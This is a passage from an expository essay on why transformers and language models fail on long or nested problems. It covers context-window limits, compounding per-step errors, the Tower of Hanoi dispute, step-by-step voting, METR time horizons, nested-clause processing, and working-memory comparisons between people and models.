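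Cui and colleagues compare the proofs to a result about circuits. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in *T* steps, then for each input length there is a circuit of about *T*² gates that solves it. A longer input needs a different circuit, so nobody concludes that a single circuit is universal.

The objection is stronger against some constructions than others. A Turing machine's tape grows too, and we don't call it a new machine each time. In Li and Wang's construction, the transformer keeps the same size in bits and only the window gets longer, which is much like adding tape. But longer runs need more layers in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction and new position codes in the one by Li, Liu and colleagues, so these two use different machines for different lengths.

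Other theorists don't count the window as part of the transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out because a finite automaton can also take strings of any length. Strobl and colleagues add that if we fix a maximum length, every problem becomes finite and the differences between the classes disappear. These are good reasons to study unlimited windows, but commercial models still have limited ones. A longer window may also require more training, since transformers often fail at lengths they weren't trained on.

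### What happens when the window is full

A fixed model can still work through a text longer than its context window, but how much it can do depends on the context manager. Cui and colleagues compare several simple context managers.

Some coding assistants replace the older part of a conversation with a summary when the window fills up. The model then continues from the summary and the next stretch of text, so the system keeps only what is in the window. A window of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and the system reads the rest of the text only once, in order. The system is therefore a finite automaton, however good the summaries are. It can't recognise mirrored strings of every length, and it can't check sums of every length if the two numbers and the proposed answer come one after another instead of in columns.

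Turing's forgetful worker also continued from a note, but he still had everything else he had written on paper. In Brösamle and Eckstein's work, a language model that continues from summaries can simulate a Turing machine only because its context window grows with the machine's tape.

Another type of context manager treats the text as a queue. The model reads the first few tokens, the manager removes the first one, and the model's new token goes on the end. Because each step removes one token and adds at most one, the queue never gets longer than the input. The system can therefore compute no more than a linear bounded automaton can.

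The model can also do at least this much, even with a window of two tokens, because the queue can serve as a tape. A mark on one token gives the head's position and the machine's state. The model copies the tokens to the end one by one and changes only those near the mark. To move the head right, it writes the right-hand neighbour with the mark on it once both that neighbour and the marked token are in the window. Moving left is harder because the model has already copied the left-hand neighbour by the time it reaches the mark. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues found a way to do all of this in 2024, and Cui and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out the necessary rules.

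If the system may add two tokens for each one it removes, the queue can grow without limit. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that this small change is enough to simulate a Turing machine. Their proof allows any fixed rule for choosing the two tokens, but Cui and colleagues only sketch how a transformer might follow such a rule.

The most direct solution is to let the model read from and write to a store outside the window, as Schuurmans proposed in 2023. At each step, the context manager fetches one symbol and puts it into a prompt along with the current state. The model returns a new symbol, a new state and a direction, and the manager saves the symbol and moves one square in that direction. The window never has to grow, because the tape is stored outside it. Minsky's universal machine has seven states and four symbols, so a model would have to respond correctly to only 28 prompts. Schuurmans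 tested a real language model on every single step of a Turing-complete language and found that it could do them all, though he didn't prove how a transformer would do them.

The model has to answer so few prompts that a printed table with 28 rows would do just as well. Nobody would call such a table intelligent, so we can infer little about the model from the system's Turing-completeness. If the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model does. For this reason, Cui and colleagues allow their managers only simple operations, such as adding a token to a list or removing one.

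In practice, the queue has to fit into a computer's memory and the outside store onto a disk, so a real system of this kind is a finite automaton in the same sense as a laptop. But a system that reads and writes files can handle longer problems with the same model and rules if we give it a bigger disk, while a system that only summarises can't use the extra space.

### How much one token counts in a long text

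Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on all inputs, even if it can read inputs of any length and write a chain of thought. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. In a long enough sum, the codes for the positions start to repeat and small attention weights round down to zero, so the model can't keep telling the sums apart.

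They then allowed unlimited precision and asked how much the model's output can change if we change a single token, other than the last, in an input of *n* tokens. The change is at most

*C* × (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) / *n*,

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the model but not on the input.

With one layer, attention scores stay within a fixed range, so each token in a text of *n* tokens gets at most a constant multiple of 1/*n* of the attention. With two layers, a change near the beginning can also reach the end through the positions in between. Position *j* picks up about 1/*j* of the change and gets about 1/*n* of the final attention. These contributions add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*, or about (ln *n*)/*n*. Each further layer adds another factor of ln *n*.

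This causes trouble in arithmetic, where changing one digit can change the answer. If two long sums differ in one digit, the model has to write different tokens for them at some point. Until then, its two texts differ only in that digit, so its outputs are almost the same. A fixed transformer therefore can't both do arithmetic at every length and always score the right token above the others by some fixed margin.

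A model that takes the highest-scoring token doesn't need a margin. For such models, Qiao and colleagues prove only that training has zero probability of producing a perfect one, and they assume there are few acceptable ways to write the chain of thought. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without such assumptions. The bound doesn't apply to the constructions that attend only to the best matches, because in them the best match gets its full weight no matter how many other tokens there are.

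The bound is much less informative for real models than it looks. With two layers, one token's maximum influence falls by a factor of 500 as the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. With 32 layers, the number that multiplies *C* is still about 2 × 10²⁹ at a million tokens, and it doesn't drop below 1 until the input reaches about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem shows that influence must fade eventually, but it can't explain why a deep model makes mistakes in a document of ordinary length.

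### Doing arithmetic one operation at a time

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent, a system that calls a model repeatedly and keeps its results in a memory, can be Turing-complete. In their design, one transformer chooses each action and another carries it out, though the same model can do both. Simple tools connect them to the memory. The agent needs about one cycle for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, and the precision it needs depends on the number of states in that machine but not on the length of the input.

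They compared single calls with such an agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the single-call version, the model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering, but it had no tools or outside memory. In the agent version, the expression was stored in memory. The model chose an operator, a tool fetched the two numbers next to it, the model calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether the model was right.

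On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than a single call with all three models tested, by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent was sometimes no more accurate than a single call, or less accurate, because every extra step is another chance to make an error.

Qiao and colleagues also counted GLM4.5-air's errors by type over all 1,300 expressions. Mistakes in arithmetic or in the order of operations fell from 341 with single calls to 126 with the agent. Answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90, but overall accuracy still rose from 73 to 83 per cent.

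The experiment is decent evidence that outside memory helps, but not that these models had reached the limits in the theorems. An expression with 30 operators takes up a tiny part of the context window, so the single call didn't fail for lack of space. Besides outside memory, the agent had the advantage that Qiao and colleagues had divided the problem into small steps for it, and it made about 60 calls to the model for an expression with 30 operators, instead of one. To separate the effect of memory from that of extra computation, they could have given the single call as many tokens as the agent used in total. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and with a stronger one, the agent might outperform a single call only on much longer expressions.

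## How programs, language models and people fail on long problems

A system that solves short problems and fails on long ones may have run out of memory. It may also have slipped in one of its many steps, or have learned a rule that only ever worked on short problems. The wrong answers alone rarely settle which it was. The way accuracy falls as the problem grows is a better clue, and what repairs it is better still:

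| Cause | How accuracy falls | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little memory | Perfect up to some size, then suddenly poor | More memory, with the same rule |
| Unreliable steps | Gradually, with no fixed limit | Checking or repeating each step |
| A rule that covers only short problems | Good at familiar lengths, poor beyond them | A different rule |

Accuracy can drop suddenly on long problems because a machine has too little memory or because it has learned a rule that works only on short ones, so finding out what fixes the drop helps show its cause. In He and Wu's work, machines that learned addition from very short examples got every 100-bit sum wrong, although they had memory to spare.

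### A search that fails above a billion items

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Searching a billion items takes about 30 looks. The program keeps two numbers, *low* and *high*, which mark the ends of the part left to search, and computes the middle as (*low* + *high*)/2.

The software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006) reported a bug in this calculation in *Extra, Extra*. Many programs store the two positions as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0.

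1. The search starts with *low* = 0 and *high* = 1,499,999,999, so it looks at item 749,999,999.
2. If the target comes later, *low* becomes 750,000,000, and *low* + *high* should be 2,249,999,999.
3. That is too large for the number format, so the sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is −1,022,483,648.
4. No item has a negative number. A Java program stops with an error, and what a C program does is unpredictable.

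Searches for items in the first half of the list still work. No search fails in a list of 2³⁰ items or fewer. With one more item, a search fails only if it reaches the last item.

The programmer Jon Bentley published a version of binary search with a proof that it was correct, yet it contained a bug that nobody noticed for two decades. Joshua Bloch's version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The bug appears only with lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Larger memories exposed the bug by making it possible to store lists that long.

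The rule of looking in the middle is sound. The program fails because the sum it uses to find the middle becomes too large for its 32-bit format, even though the machine has room for 1.5 billion items. Computing the middle as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 solves the problem, because no number in the calculation is larger than *high*. The repaired program works for every position that fits the number format, and a longer list needs a wider format.

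### How small errors add up

A processor almost never gets a step wrong, so a program can be exact right up to its limit. A language model has some chance of error at every step. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. To find the length at which this chance has fallen to *s*, we set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms:

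*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting every step right falls to one half after about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99).

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of 255 steps without error | Chance of 1,023 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 7.7% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77.5% | 35.9% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97.5% | 90.3% |

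*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula also predicts that if the error rate is constant, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will make its first mistake at about step 100 on average, whether the task has 1,000 steps or 4,000. If the first mistake tends to come earlier on the longer task, something other than a constant error rate must be the cause.

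### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. One simple method is to move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk in between.

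In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a program to check every move. Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The models' success rates began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero beyond that. Near the collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, though most were well below their token limits. Putting a correct method in the prompt made no difference.

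Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, saw this as evidence for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. The networks in the benchmark by Delétang and colleagues failed in this way on longer strings. Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. But he argued that people often fail for lack of memory, which can't explain the failures of a system with gigabytes of it.

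Others blamed the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 disks. In someone else's replication, a model had cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Apple had also tested a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, and gave the models zero on larger versions that had no solution.

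Output limits explain only part of the collapse. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, and the full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40, long before any output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

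The models also had enough memory, because each move in the list names a disk and the peg it goes to, so a model can find any disk by looking up its latest move. Random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause of the mistakes either. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, but with random choice it still solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles.

The remaining explanation is that individual steps are unreliable, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. Claude made its first mistake at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve. On the river puzzle it went wrong after about four moves, even in a version that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger versions of that puzzle, which supports Marcus's argument. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could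 solve the puzzle with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is for a model.

The programs for 15 disks show that these models had the rule in some form, though this evidence is weaker than it seems because the same program is common on the web. Still, the models could write a method that works for any number of disks and then fail to carry it out for 255 moves.

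### Losing track of a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. In the first experiments, the models had to give the total immediately, without a chain of thought.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being right after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, though the model had to carry forward only one number.

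To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured their accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text hardly affected them. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues a series of mistakes with another mistake.

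Deleting the earlier turns improved the models' performance, but making the models larger didn't. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six words at once. The table shows how many words some 2025 reasoning models could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column shows what the formula implies if errors are independent.

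| Model | Words | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column is a rough guide, because a model can also add the numbers in groups, and then an error doesn't pass through every later step. Still, differences in accuracy this small wouldn't show up on a test of ten words.

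### A million moves without a mistake

If the steps are unreliable and the rule is sound, checking every step should be enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length. Each call gave the model the method, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Like the agent that did arithmetic one operation at a time, the model was never given the rest of the problem.

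The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. A simple argument shows how much this helps. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and the right one wins with the votes right, wrong, right, right, right. If we swap every vote, we get a series in which the wrong answer wins. The first series has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair of series. With a lead of *k* votes, the right answer therefore wins with probability

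*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. If the model votes repeatedly on each move until one answer leads by two votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, and the chance of a perfect run is 35 per cent. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

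Voting works like this only if the errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Some moves were still unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers in the wrong format. It discarded answers longer than 750 tokens too, because long answers were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent for shorter ones.

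The run finished without a mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the model's error rate per move in this set-up stayed about the same.

The voting has to take place at every step. If each call covered 10,000 moves, a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each move would get all of them right about once in 22,000 attempts, so almost none of the answers being voted on would be correct. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on a model's answers helped only slightly.

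The models failed when Shojaee and colleagues supplied a method and when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the task into short pieces. Meyerson and colleagues did both and added voting, which probably helps explain why their result was different. Knowing the previous move probably matters too. With the simple method, a player who knows the position and the last move can work out the next one immediately, while a player who knows only the position has to analyse the whole stack.

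This is good evidence that unreliable steps were the main obstacle once the model had a method and a short prompt. We can infer little from it about problems for which nobody has supplied the method or divided the work into steps. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out the steps from devising them, and they accept that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

### Long software tasks in 2026

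Newer models can do far longer tasks than the models in these experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

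By June 2026 METR could no longer find the upper limit of the best models' time horizons. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. In November, METR (2026) rated Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The exact horizons are uncertain, but the trend is reliable. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

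These horizons are so long partly because mistakes in software can be corrected, whereas *p*ⁿ assumes that any mistake ruins the result. A programmer or a model can run the program, see it fail and fix it. This takes time, but it means that a model with imperfect steps can work for much longer than the formula allows.

The remaining failures look different, and many seem to involve judgement. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose the wrong measures of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on both checkable tasks and work that requires judgement for METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations designed by models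 useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A larger context window wouldn't do much about these failures, and neither would voting across repeated attempts if the model makes the same poor choice every time. The failures are consistent with a model following a rule that doesn't cover the case. Developers train models heavily on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but have much less training material for tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good.

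Short tasks can need judgement too, so length itself may not be the problem, but long tasks tend to be vaguer at work than on a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because METR did not measure these horizons itself, the gap is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against the tests.

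### Nested clauses

People fail even on short problems if the parts are nested. George Miller and Noam Chomsky discussed why in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963). A well-known example from that time is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." The reader has to remember three nouns until their verbs appear in reverse order: the dog chased, the cat killed, the rat ate.

Miller and Chomsky blamed the reader's finite memory rather than the rule for nesting, which is again the distinction between competence and performance. The sentence "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt" supports their explanation. It describes the same events as the nested sentence, but each clause is nearly finished before the next begins. We can add as many clauses as we like without confusing anybody, so the trouble must come from the unfinished clauses and not from the number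 of clauses or events.

Three unfinished clauses is still very few, since most people can repeat a list of more than three digits. In 1965 Chomsky suggested another limit, that the mind may have difficulty starting a procedure while it is still carrying out the same one. Similar nouns may also interfere with one another.

Writers rarely nest clauses deeply. In 2007 the linguist Fred Karlsson published a study of 119 sentences with more than one level of nesting, from seven European languages. He found at most three levels in writing and hardly any multiple nesting in speech. The pattern of the rat, the cat and the dog didn't occur. If memory limits nesting, we would expect it to go deeper in writing than in speech, because writers and readers can look back. But a grammar with a maximum depth of three would produce the same corpus, and writers also avoid sentences they know will annoy their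 readers.

"The letter that the clerk who the manager had hired last year arrived on Monday" sounds almost acceptable, although it lacks a verb for what the clerk did with the letter. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English speakers rated sentences missing such a verb no worse than complete ones. They proposed that readers run short of memory and forget that one of the verbs is still to come.

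Later results are hard to explain by memory limits alone. Shravan Vasishth and colleagues found in 2010 that German readers stumble when the verb is missing from a German sentence. In 2016 Stefan Frank, Thijs Trompenaars and Vasishth found the same for Dutch readers in Dutch. But when German and Dutch speakers read English, they overlooked the missing verb, as English speakers do. Their memory capacity is the same in either language, but their experience of the languages differs, since German and Dutch often put several verbs together at the end of a sentence and English rarely does. A single recurrent network that Frank and his co-workers trained on both Dutch and English showed the same difference between the two languages.

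People seem to fail for two reasons. The easy version of the rat sentence, and the help that people get from pencil and paper, suggest that they know the right rule but have too little memory to apply it. The missing verbs suggest that people's expectations also depend on the patterns they have met, and that English readers have met too few deeply nested sentences to expect the third verb.

The strongest language models handle deeply nested sentences better than people do. Daniel Hardt reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was highly accurate even with three or four levels of nesting, unlike people and weaker models. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), GPT-5 answered 46.8 per cent of questions correctly on garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, and 93.7 per cent on other difficult structures,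 so its main difficulty was choosing an interpretation rather than keeping track of unfinished clauses.

Judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a separate skill. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) compared ChatGPT-4 with 80 people on four kinds of sentence, including nested sentences with and without a missing verb. Overall, the model judged 80 per cent of the sentences correctly and people 76 per cent, but the model did better only on the grammatical ones, so its higher score isn't evidence that it notices a missing verb more reliably than people do.

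*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models have no real division between competence and performance, because nothing suggests that more time or working memory would change how they handle nesting. This is too strong as a general claim about models, since a chain of thought gives a model more of both and helps it with many other tasks. The paper has a stronger case that such models don't explain why each added level of nesting is harder for people. A transformer can attend to every noun in the sentence when it reaches the verbs, while a listener has only what remains in memory. The recurrent network that missed English verbs is closer to the listener, because it can't look back either. A fairer comparison with a transformer would give people the printed sentence and as much time as they want.

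## Whether people and language models share a working-memory limit

On several classic memory tasks, language models become less accurate as the number of items grows, just as people do, and they make similar mistakes. This happens even though a transformer can access its whole context window. Some researchers conclude that people and models share a limit.

### Seven digits, four squares

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits, and that this number varies little with the kind of item. A decimal digit carries over three times as much information as a binary digit, yet people can repeat almost as many decimal digits as binary ones. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, the groups into which a person organizes the material. Someone who has learned to read binary digits in threes can remember 110010111001 as 6271,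 which is four chunks instead of twelve. Miller described a colleague who grouped binary digits in fives and could repeat 40 of them.

Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven is too high an estimate, because people remember more by silently rehearsing a list and grouping its items. In experiments that prevent both, for example by making people repeat a word aloud, most adults can keep only three to five chunks.

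Steven Luck and Edward Vogel had found a similar number for vision in 1997. They showed people between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later the squares came back, sometimes with one colour changed. With up to three squares, people were almost always right about whether anything had changed. Their accuracy fell steadily from four squares to twelve.

A memory with room for exactly four squares would give roughly this result. Suppose the experimenter shows eight squares and then asks about one. Half the time that square is among the four in memory, and the person knows the answer. Otherwise the person guesses and is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 75 per cent. With *N* squares and room for *K* of them, accuracy is (1 + *K*/*N*)/2, which falls to 67 per cent for twelve squares.

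### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Psychologists have three main explanations for the limit:

- Memory has a few fixed slots, each of which holds one item. Anything beyond that leaves no trace.
- Memory is a single resource that people divide among all the items. Each extra item makes the others less precise.
- People store the items, but similar items corrupt one another or compete when a person tries to recall one of them.

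Change detection can't separate these explanations, since a rough memory of eight colours would also make changes hard to spot. In 2008 Weiwei Zhang and Luck therefore asked people to mark the colour they remembered on a colour wheel. Some answers clustered around the correct colour and others looked like random guesses. When the number of squares increased from three to six, the share of guesses rose sharply but the cluster stayed about as narrow, as expected if memory has a fixed number of slots. With fewer than three squares, people were more precise. Zhang and Luck suggested that several slots can then hold copies of the same item, which would improve precision because averaging *n* independent copies divides the typical error by √*n*.

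In the same year, Paul Bays and Masud Husain found that precision already drops between one item and two and keeps falling, with no break at four. That fits a shared resource better. A year later, Bays and colleagues showed that some of the apparent guesses were accurate reports of the wrong square's colour, as interference predicts.

In 2014 Ronald van den Berg, Edward Awh and Wei Ji Ma tested 32 combinations of these ideas against data from ten experiments with 164 people. In the combination that fit best, precision varied from item to item, people remembered about six items on average, and when there were eight items, they reported the wrong one in about a sixth of their answers. The standard versions of both the slot theory and the resource theory fit much worse.

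In 2017 Kirsten Adam, Vogel and Awh had people report all six colours in a display, in any order they liked. The early reports were accurate, but about three of the six reports were no better than chance, which looks like strong evidence for slots. Mark Schurgin, John Wixted and Timothy Brady replied in 2020 that what looks like guessing may come from how people see colour. Beyond a certain distance on the wheel, all colours look about equally different from the right one. Once they allowed for this, a single measure of memory strength explained both the precise answers and the apparent guesses. So researchers still disagree about whether some items leave no trace in memory or only a very weak one.

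Experiments on memory for words and letters provide separate evidence for interference. In 1962 Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood asked people to remember three letters while counting backwards for up to 18 seconds. People forgot almost nothing on the first trial and much more on later ones. The number of letters and the delay were the same each time, so neither a shortage of slots nor the passage of time can explain the difference. The earlier letters must have interfered with memory for the later ones. Delos Wickens later found that memory recovers when the material changes, for instance from letters to digits.

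Interference is also the easiest of the three explanations to apply to language models, because it doesn't require anything to be missing from memory.

### Matching the letter N places back

Much of the comparison between people and models uses the N-back task. Letters appear one at a time, and for each one the person must say whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of K, T, R, T is a match. The last letter of K, R, T, T is a lure, because it repeats a recent letter from the wrong distance. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts typical human accuracy at about 98 per cent for 1-back, 91 for 2-back and 75 for 3-back. People also say "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters.

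Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 models. The prompt had three solved examples and then a sequence of 24 letters, with the right answers to earlier letters filled in so that a model couldn't build on its own mistakes. The score, called sensitivity or *d*′, compares how often a model says "match" to real matches with how often it says "match" to non-matches. It is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart, and a model can't raise it just by favouring one answer.

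| Letters back | Median sensitivity | Largest model | A model with the median score, if both kinds of error are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 | Says "match" to 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 68% and 32% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 | 60% and 40% |

The errors were concentrated on lures. In the two-back task, the median model labelled 79 per cent of lures that were one place off as matches, but only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

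These models are old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Gong needed public weights to examine the models' internal workings, so the results explain how such models fail but may not apply to the best models of 2026.

### Finding the letter and misreading it

One possible cause is that attention is too imprecise, so a model sometimes confuses two back with three back and reads the neighbouring letter. Gong and Zhang proposed that attention was responsible in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024). Another possibility is that attention finds the right letter, but information about other letters also affects the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues favoured this explanation in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that models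 store several items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones.

Gong tested both on the trials the models got wrong. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which process the text independently. To find the heads that mattered most, Gong ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed.

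When the median model missed a real match, its five most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. They favoured a neighbouring letter in only 16 per cent of misses at two back, 7 per cent at three back and 8 per cent at four back. In the largest model, however, the top five heads attended to the wrong letter in 68 per cent of misses at two back and 51 per cent at three back. Individual heads matter less in large models, so five of them may not show where the model as a whole attends.

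Lures gave the opposite result. In over 90 per cent of the cases where a model mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring letter, usually the lure, got more attention than the target. Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to copies of the current letter, and on these trials the only copy is at the lure. The model then has to detect that the copy is in the wrong place. A simple classifier could do this from the model's internal values. Given one match and one lure at two back, it picked out the match nearly every time, while the model's own preference did so in only 63 per cent of pairs. The information needed to reject lures was therefore present in the models but had little effect on their answers.

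Gong then changed the models' internal values in two ways. The first, sharpening the attention of the top three heads, raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. For the second, Gong found the directions in the internal values that distinguish the 20 letters, and halved the component along those directions for every earlier letter except the target. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 cases, by a median of 0.60. The largest model's sensitivity at three back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which was better than its unaided score at two back. Removing randomly chosen directions instead had no effect.

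The experiment is good evidence that competing letters cause the errors, but the comparison between the two changes is weaker evidence that models find the right letter and misread it. Sharpening makes a head concentrate on whatever it already favours, so it can't help when the head favours the lure. Blurring every letter but the target also marks which letter matters, and that would help a model that had been attending to the wrong one. Most of the gain came from false alarms, which fell from 23 to 9 per cent, while hits rose only from 81 to 83 per cent. In false alarms on lures, attention was usually off the target, so the claim that models misread the right letter rests mainly on the misses.

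### A task that two layers can solve

The architecture doesn't force this limit on the models. Gong also trained tiny transformers only on N-back. Those with one layer got worse as N grew. They struggle because such a model adds up a separate contribution from each letter it attends to. If the attention weights are fixed, the total for AA plus the total for BB equals the total for AB plus the total for BA, so the model can't rate both matches above both mismatches. It can detect a match only by changing where it attends.

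In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy the letter that appeared N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter. Those models scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every distance from one to six. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that a two-layer transformer could learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, though much larger models trained on ordinary text did not. The limit therefore seems to come from what models learn in general training.

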